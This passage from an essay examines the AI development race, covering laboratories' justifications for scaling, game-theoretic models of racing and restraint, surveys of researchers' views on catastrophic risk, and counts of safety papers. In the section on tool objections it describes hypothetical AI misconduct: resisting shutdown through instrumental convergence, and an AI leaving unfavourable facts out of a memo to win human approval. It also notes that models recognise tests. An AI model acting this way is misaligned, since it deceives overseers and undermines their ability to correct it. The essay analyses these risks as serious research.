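The argument also exaggerates how little one laboratory can do. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction a common limit would achieve, but it is still enormous if the numbers are right. Slowing down alone would also ruin the laboratory commercially. By Gan's formulas, it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the main prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. The laboratory could truthfully cite this loss as a reason not to slow down, but it could not claim that slowing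 down would achieve nothing.

### "Safety research needs the most capable models"

A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By contrast, he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

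If that is right, the argument largely no longer applies in its original form. It was a reason to build models good enough to study, and those models now exist, so it has become a reason to spend longer studying them. Amodei accepts this and cites it as one reason he now wants to slow down. The danger is that a laboratory can repeat the argument for each new generation, since the next model will always have some property the current one lacks.

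The argument also assumes that the extra time would have gone to experiments, when it could have gone to legislation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in this time AI can go from a toy to something of world importance. A pause in 2023 would have reduced that gap. He replies that laws written before the risks took shape would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This is a fair point about detailed technical rules, but it applies less to the basic powers he now wants governments to have, such as blocking the release of a model that fails independent tests.

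Safety researchers could do the same work on a model they did not build if the company that built it gave them enough access. Laboratories have been reluctant to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company much as employees do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the access has fallen short of that because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Competition is therefore part of the reason safety researchers need to work for one of the competing laboratories.

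### "A careful leader can raise standards for everyone"

Amodei calls this the race to the top and describes how it works through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. A recent example is the promise about evaluators, which Anthropic made in September 2026. Altman soon called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported.

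Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices nowhere near good enough. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

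Rivals will also copy some practices more readily than others. Publishing a safety technique or giving evaluators access helps a company recruit and requires fairly little sacrifice. A company that slows development loses customers, and its rivals gain by not slowing down too. The race to the top is therefore least likely to work on speed, which is what the race model is about. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, which is evidence of sincerity but not that competitors also slowed down.

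Outsiders also have reason for doubt because the company setting the example profits from its success. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the situation to Boeing's. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Boeing had an excellent reputation and strong reasons to avoid crashes, which suggests that neither is enough to ensure safety when a rival is ahead.

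### "China is close behind"

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he wished there were more time before AI reached human level. The moderator suggested that he could just slow down. According to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, Amodei answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. President Trump rejects any slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins".

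In the race model, a laboratory is hostile to a rival when it places a low value on that rival's safe win. It can be hostile in this sense without bearing a grudge, if it thinks the rival would use a perfectly safe AI to dominate the world. The stronger this belief, the more risk the laboratory will accept to avoid losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI for the same reason. A race would also leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

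Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, there would be less reason to assume that the country that built it could control it.

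The reply is that nobody can safely wait to find out, because a small lead might grow quickly once models help to build their successors. But this is a reason to stay ahead, not to go as fast as possible. The size of the American lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down, and Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts this limit. He would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and says that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little of it. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. If either of them is right, the Chinese threat does not explain the current speed, and competition among American companies is the more likely cause.

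But the restrictions may make an agreement with China harder. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese government dismissed the call as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported.

### Promises to slow down if others do

Some laboratories have promised restraint on condition that others show it too, or that a better project exists. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it left the details to later agreements, so no rival could have relied on the promise.

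At Davos in 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other large AI company were willing to join. He said, "I think so", and added that he had always hoped laboratories would collaborate as AGI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Amodei also said he would prefer this, but that it was very hard to reach "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

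Such statements can be sincere and still change nothing. In the worked case, two teams that both choose complete safety expect 0.75 each instead of the nothing they end up with, so both would gladly sign an agreement. But a team that then secretly lowers its safety level to 0.99 expects 0.99, so both also have a reason to break it. A fine could remove the temptation, but if inspectors caught half of all cheats, it would have to be at least 0.48, or nearly half the value of winning.

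Enforcement matters less if the danger is great enough that a laboratory would rather stop if its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the better firm's technology gets ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and each firm will hold back without a government forcing it to. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

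*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result: players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Each player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so its size cancels out when a player decides whether to move first. The results differ largely because of whether one side's restraint can influence the other's. Stopping saves nobody if a rival will press ahead regardless, but it may lead the rival to stop as well if the rival can see the pause and also wants to survive.

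Monitoring is essential if competing laboratories are to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Laboratories keep their newest models private for some time, so a company could pull well ahead before anyone noticed. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safer, but their result concerns learning that a rival is close behind, which is a reason to hurry. Learning that a rival has slowed down is a reason to slow down too.

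Better monitoring does not always lead firms to stop. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to let the rival go first, and both may wait. Two firms that are not reckless also race to disaster if each thinks it fairly likely that the other is reckless and will never stop.

Amodei's main proposal for making promises verifiable is to keep outside evaluators permanently inside each laboratory, as some banking supervisors work inside banks. They could see private models and training methods, so they could detect cheating sooner and make it less attractive. But evaluators can only report what they find, so somebody else has to impose penalties. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it will not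 slow the race. A law that only blocked the release of unsafe models would leave a similar gap, because a laboratory could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Another approach is to make losing less bad for the loser. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a pledge by AI companies to share any extraordinary profits. If the leader were ahead by 0.08 and hostility were 0.5, the leader's safety level would be 0.16. If sharing made losing 90% as good as winning, hostility would fall to 0.1 and the safety level would rise to 0.8. Companies would have to sign the pledge before anyone knew who would win, and it would have to be enforceable in court.

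Governments might also agree to binding limits out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve them better than a race. A country confident of winning has more reason to refuse, so an agreement may be easier to reach while it is unclear who would win.

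Some laboratories, though, might refuse such a deal. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of authoritarian rivals, but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. His answer would show whether competition is what keeps Anthropic going, or whether it would keep building more capable models even without rivals, in which case a credible agreement would affect only how fast it did so.

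## What researchers think of safety arguments and what changes their minds

Laboratories can race only if researchers are willing to build the models. Researchers who found the safety critiques convincing could refuse, move to safety research or press their employers to slow down. Two recent surveys seem to conflict on how many are convinced. In one, 3% of AI researchers said their greatest worry was existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. In the other, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

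### Their greatest worries

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In June and July 2024, this University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, which is 4.3% of the people invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Of the people analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

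The team hand-sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Public misunderstanding of AI, its general effects on society, and hype came next, at about 5% each. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, and existential risk for 3.4%, with answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Another 1% worried most that progress might stall.

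The figure for existential risk is low partly because the team divided the answers into 50 categories, whose average share was 2.7%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety brings the total to at most 12%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, combines the categories for misuse in the same way in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and reports that nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. So researchers were about twice as likely to mention people misusing AI as to mention what advanced AI might do by itself.

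Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of them also saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. It adds that they answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before replying.

### What they will agree with

The 77% comes from a much smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The participants, two-thirds of them academics, rated nine statements, eight of which are shortened below. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give average answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

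| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
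| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first and third rows add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. Adding the first and fourth rows shows that at least 19% thought researchers should be concerned but AGI was too distant to worry about. These views are compatible, since AI might cause a catastrophe without being generally intelligent. But they show that a person doesn't have to believe much about AI risk to be among the 77%.

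### Why 3% and 77% are compatible

Researchers can agree that catastrophic risks deserve concern and still worry most about something else. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single greatest worry, so respondents who named misinformation usually did not name extinction. Field asked whether people agreed with a statement, and they could agree with as many statements as they liked. Field's statement also covered catastrophes far short of extinction, and it was about what researchers ought to be concerned about rather than what worried the respondents themselves.

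It is easy to agree that a grave danger deserves attention, even if it isn't your greatest worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Neither survey asked whether AI was respondents' greatest worry, and for most of the voters it probably was not.

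The 3% is evidence of researchers' priorities, and the 77% is evidence of what they consider a legitimate concern. Neither figure measures how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Asking for a probability

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey so far of researchers' views on AI safety arguments, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents had published at six leading venues. Some were asked what probability they put on AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others got variants of the question. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

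These numbers are not very reliable. When asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. When asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, 51% did. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small, but the figure for the narrower question should have been clearly lower if respondents had answered carefully.

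Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the questions and the survey's funding links to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for odds at all, because doing so treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply from the organisation behind the survey, says that four versions of the question gave similar results. That is a good answer to the complaint that one odd wording produced the 5%, but it does not show that AI researchers are good at estimating these odds. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

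The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016, in an earlier version of the survey, to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which surveyed 524 machine learning researchers with a response rate of about 20%, also found that a strong majority wanted safety research prioritised. Language researchers were more sceptical in a 2022 survey, in which only 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. About 5% of those invited responded.

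More recent estimates sound alarming but use a lower threshold for harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts, collected in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings and may revise them after reading one another's reasons. The experts expect that if companies and governments carry on as now, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk will each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the study defines a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. That sum is about a seventh of what the four biggest technology companies plan to spend on capital projects this year, and a bad enough cyberattack might cause such a loss without threatening anyone's survival. The panel also includes many policy and governance specialists,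 so its answers are not directly comparable with those of machine learning researchers.

### Objections to the loss-of-control argument

Surveys of this kind leave researchers little room to explain their reasons. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who hoped to interest more researchers in alignment, interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented two arguments for why highly intelligent systems would be dangerous: they will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

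Fifty-five people called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. For the second argument, the numbers were 55 and 36. This way of counting favours the arguments, because a person who accepted one and later rejected it still counts as accepting it. The sceptics most often said that researchers would solve the problem during normal development, that testing would catch errors before release, or that nobody would design a system with such a dangerous objective. Field later drew the nine survey statements from 42 of these interviews.

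#### "It is too far off"

In 2022, 22% of Gates's interviewees thought humanity would never build AGI. Of those who thought it would, only about a third expected it within 50 years. A distant danger can still deserve attention now if preventing it takes a long time. Grace and colleagues asked about Stuart Russell's version of the safety argument, in which an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Most respondents considered this problem harder than others in AI, which is a reason to start working on it early.

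Recent progress has also weakened the premise. In 2022, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060; a year later, the date was 2047. The 2023 respondents also thought AI was more than a decade away from an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. According to The Korea Times, OpenAI's models have since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. That does not prove that general intelligence is near, and as recently as 2025 many researchers doubted that scaling would ever produce it. But because the timetable that once seemed reassuring has already been wrong by years, sceptics now need an argument about what current methods cannot do.

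#### "It is speculation"

One of Field's respondents complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to predicting the future from a graph: "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." Laboratories routinely make such predictions and spend billions of dollars based on them. The objection still has some merit, because scaling laws predict a model's average error far better than they predict its abilities, and the safety argument depends on particular abilities and motives.

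Researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to human extinction, even though there can be no direct evidence of an extinction that has not happened. Dario Amodei argues that newer models make this testing easier. Jared Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise tests, which would once have sounded like a thought experiment. Such evidence makes it less plausible that testing before release will catch every problem, but it does not establish the last and largest step, that people would be unable to regain control.

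The objection also applies to some of the sceptics' own replies, because the belief that engineers will solve alignment in the ordinary course of development is a forecast too. That belief is reasonable in that engineers have made many dangerous technologies safer. But aircraft designers could learn from crashes because those crashes didn't threaten humanity as a whole, and a serious alignment failure might.

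#### "Models are only tools"

One objection to safety arguments is that AI is a tool, and a tool such as a hammer does not resist being put away. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is, even if they have no fear of death. Gates gave the example of an AI running a company whose plans need human approval. If its objective rewards getting plans approved, it does better by leaving unfavorable facts out of its one-page memo.

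The interviewees who rejected this argument mostly said that designers would choose a different objective, or that people or other AI systems would watch for such behaviour. Developers might do those things well, but that doesn't show that a system can't behave this way. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train models to complete tasks, so the models have more in common with Gates's example than the text predictors of early 2022 did. It is still unclear whether anything in them deserves to be called a goal. Field found that people who see AI as a tool also tend to think that its risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. Evidence about whether models resist correction would therefore bear on several of their beliefs.

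### Present harm and future harm

The remaining objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm already under way. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees volunteered that misuse was a bigger problem than misaligned AI. One of Field's respondents was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" than about evil machines. O'Donovan and colleagues argue at length that a few powerful people dominate the public debate, and that the field of AI safety has put speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different groups. In their survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry. They want researchers and policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

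People who stress future harm reply that even a 5% chance of extinction would outweigh almost any other problem. This argument depends on the probability, and the surveys are weak evidence for it. The same people can also make a sounder argument, that victims of present harm can complain, sue and vote, while nobody can do so over a future catastrophe until it is too late. Even so, many victims of present harm have very little power.

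Researchers who worry about one kind of harm do not seem to worry less about the other. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven worrying scenarios, 86% of respondents thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make weapons such as engineered viruses. More than 30% said so of every scenario on the list, including powerful AI with the wrong goals. The five most severe risks in Saeri and colleagues' study also include both kinds, with false information and the concentration of power alongside dangerous capabilities. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment, and also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%).

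Institutions have a harder choice, because grant money and parliamentary time spent on one problem aren't available for another. The two camps may also want opposite remedies. Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, which would help break up the power of a few companies. But people who fear that someone will use such a model to design a virus, or that nobody could recall it if it misbehaved, have good reason to want it kept closed. The camps could still agree on outside audits and legal responsibility for harm, and companies can more easily avoid satisfying either camp when each treats the other mainly as a distraction.

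### What changes their minds

Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees five to six months later, and 82 replied. 42 of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had done something new at work because of it. Those are high shares for a single conversation of less than an hour. However, Gates did not ask in which direction their beliefs had moved. People who had rejected the first argument were somewhat more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it, and some may have become surer of their objections. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds without the interview.

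Interviewees' stated interest in alignment research was a poor predictor of what they did later. None of the 13 who had said they might like to work on it reported doing anything new. The 12 who did report doing something new had either said no or not given an answer.

Gates also worked on a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences rated eight written or recorded introductions to AI safety on how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was. Their favourite was "More Is Different for AI", a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Technical pieces by people in the field generally did better than philosophical ones, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI might seek power came last. The participants wanted empirical evidence and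 disliked speculation and appeals to fear.

This does not show that technical writing persuades researchers of the danger. One commenter noticed that the least popular pieces were also the most direct about extinction, so readers may have disliked the conclusion more than the style. Readers also knew who had written each piece and went through the pieces in a fixed order. The second most popular piece was a talk by Gates, who is not a machine learning researcher. The study measured whether readers liked the pieces, but not whether the pieces changed their minds.

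Field did measure this, by having each participant rate the nine statements before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. One was an excerpt from Russell on alignment. Another was Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns about several technologies, and a third was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

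Before reading, participants gave an average of 3.92 out of 5 to the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 3.13 to the statement that people overstate them. Afterwards both averages had moved slightly towards concern, but neither change was statistically significant. The three warnings had much the same effect as the WIRED article, although readers found Russell the most convincing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It is good evidence that reading a famous warning for five minutes will not convert a sceptical researcher, but little evidence about whether a course or a year of conversations would.

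The biggest change in any of these studies came from events. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything moved 13 years closer. Yet the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, and support for giving safety research more priority rose by only two points. Researchers evidently do not conclude that AI is more dangerous just because it is advancing faster than they expected. The 2023 survey included four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

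### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubts?

Many researchers do not know the safety literature. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that just 21% had heard of it, but in the paper itself 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. People who knew the term were less likely to think that AI would be just a tool or that an off switch would always work. Field therefore suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it.

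The correlations are weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with trusting the off switch and −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks. Differences in familiarity would account for about 9% of the variation in the first belief and 5% in the second. Familiarity had no significant relationship with agreement with the statement that 77% accepted. The results for the "AI alignment problem", which far more respondents knew about, were even weaker.

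Even these correlations may be due in large part to a few people. Field found most of the safety researchers through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, the safety programme that hosted the survey. They know the vocabulary because they work in the field, and most of them presumably chose the field because they were worried. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. If those seven averaged two steps higher than everyone else on the five-step scale of familiarity with instrumental convergence, they could account for most of the −0.23 correlation. An analysis without them would be more informative about ordinary researchers.

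Causation may also run in the other direction, since researchers who are already uneasy about AI have more reason to read about alignment than those who think AGI is a fantasy. Familiarity and concern would go together under both this explanation and Field's, so a survey taken at a single time can't be used to tell which is correct.

Explaining the arguments to people who don't know them is a better test of whether ignorance is the main obstacle. Most of Gates's interviewees had not heard of AI alignment, but about half of those people accepted the first argument when they heard it, compared with about six in ten of those who already knew of alignment. If ignorance were the main obstacle, far more of the newcomers should have accepted it. Field's reading experiment supports the same conclusion. People can also have the idea without being familiar with the term. 51% of Field's respondents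 expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, while 37% knew anything about instrumental convergence beyond its name.

The objections in Gates's interviews mostly came from people who had just had the argument explained to them. They disagreed about how soon AGI would come, how well engineers would cope and whether a model can have goals, and defining the terms would not settle those disagreements. Unfamiliarity probably still explains some of the doubt, especially among people who know the argument only from films.

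### From concern to a change of work

Researchers who accept there is a problem do not necessarily think they should work on it. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 54% considered the problem Russell describes very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many of Gates's interviewees said that alignment was not their problem to solve, that they had other skills and interests, or that they would need to see examples in current systems first. Many also assumed that companies, governments or society would take care of it.

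Researchers also disagree about whether the field should slow down. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress worldwide would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. About half of Field's respondents wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, and the rest wanted it later or never. So a laboratory that keeps scaling is not overriding a consensus among researchers. Regulation has wider support. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024 and found that they, like the public, wanted more of it.

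The most common worries also give researchers little reason to change what they build. If the main danger is that criminals or careless customers will misuse a model, the obvious remedies are laws, safeguards and better education for users. Karanam notes that this emphasis matches the position of technology enthusiasts who want governments to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. Two-thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents still thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and most thought that industry has too much influence over research priorities. But researchers can hold all these opinions and continue to work on larger models.

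The researchers Gates interviewed who were open to alignment research mostly wanted to learn more first, and to have a specific technical problem close to their existing work. That is a reasonable request from people whose careers depend on a specialty, and a lab can meet it by creating a job on its safety team while the rest of its staff train the next model.

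## How safety work grows without displacing scaling

The field has not ignored its safety critics altogether. Safety research grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. These figures come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers the conferences accepted in that period.

### Counting safety papers

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety (risks from advanced or misaligned models); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

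| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,692 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,643 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,643 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,950 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,518 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,535 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 11,505 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 10,980 |

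Between 2019 and 2025, the last complete year, the yearly number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, while the number of other papers quadrupled from a much higher base. Safety papers rose by 735 a year and other papers by 8,813, or twelve for every extra safety paper. The conferences accept 20–30% of submissions, so they expand as submissions rise, and a safety paper does not have to displace another paper. Many of the other papers have nothing to do with scaling, and some are about fairness or reliability. But if safety has drawn researchers away from other subjects, the field has easily replaced them.

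Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Training models to follow human intentions accounts for 457, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs for 298, and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, for 286. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception. An argument that developers should slow down or stop would belong under policy and governance (26 papers) or strategy and forecasting (8), together 1.5% of the total. However, technical conferences attract technical papers, and the count leaves out the reports and blog posts where much of the wider debate takes place.

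Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers available in full did. Researchers elsewhere have evidently taken up the subject, though the safety label may also now be applied to work they were already doing. The classification did not measure whether a paper bears on catastrophic risk. Abstracts may also make papers look more relevant to safety than they are, because authors use them to explain why their work matters.

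Secrecy probably inflates the safety share too. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* applied a similar method to the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but the search missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. One commenter pointed out that the laboratories often publish safety research but rarely share what makes their best models more capable. A complete count would therefore include a great deal of unpublished capability research.

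### Why other counts disagree

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, found about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. Their number had grown by 312%, but they made up only about 2% of AI research, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. Stanford HAI found no growth in safety's share of the field. These counts define both safety and the field differently.

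| Count | What counts as safety | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 classification | Risks from advanced or misaligned models | Three conferences | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| ETO | Making AI work as intended with few side effects | All AI research in English | About 2% in 2018–2023 |
| Stanford HAI | Keywords for privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | Four general AI conferences | About 8% in 2025, roughly flat since 2019 |

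ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes explainability, bias and robustness to noisy data, so its definition is much broader than the conference classification. ETO still finds a smaller share of safety research because it compares safety with everything published about AI. Medical applications alone make up about a tenth of those publications, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and someone who trains a network to read X-rays has little reason to write about alignment.

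Newer country figures from ETO imply about 56,000 safety articles for 2019–2024, roughly 3% of the total. Over those years, safety articles with an American author increased by 66%, compared with 35% for all American AI articles. In China the increases were 365% and 119%. Safety's share of AI research is therefore growing on this measure as well, but research on large language models grew much faster, by 886% worldwide.

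Stanford HAI counted 329 papers on responsible AI at six conferences in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. At the general conferences, their share of all papers has stayed about the same. Since the count includes fairness and privacy, the share of papers on advanced AI may have grown while the share on older concerns fell. That cannot be the whole explanation, because classifying by keywords and by language model will also give different results for many individual papers. Still, there is much better evidence that the field has listened to worries about losing control of AI than to worries about discrimination or surveillance.

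### From objection to research problem

People can draw two conclusions from the story of King Midas. One is that nobody should build a very powerful machine until people know how to give it the right objective. The other is that researchers need a way to train models on goals that nobody can write down. Only the second gives researchers something to work on. They can run experiments that produce a score, and conferences give credit for better scores. This work doesn't require anyone to train smaller models, and a larger one may well score higher.

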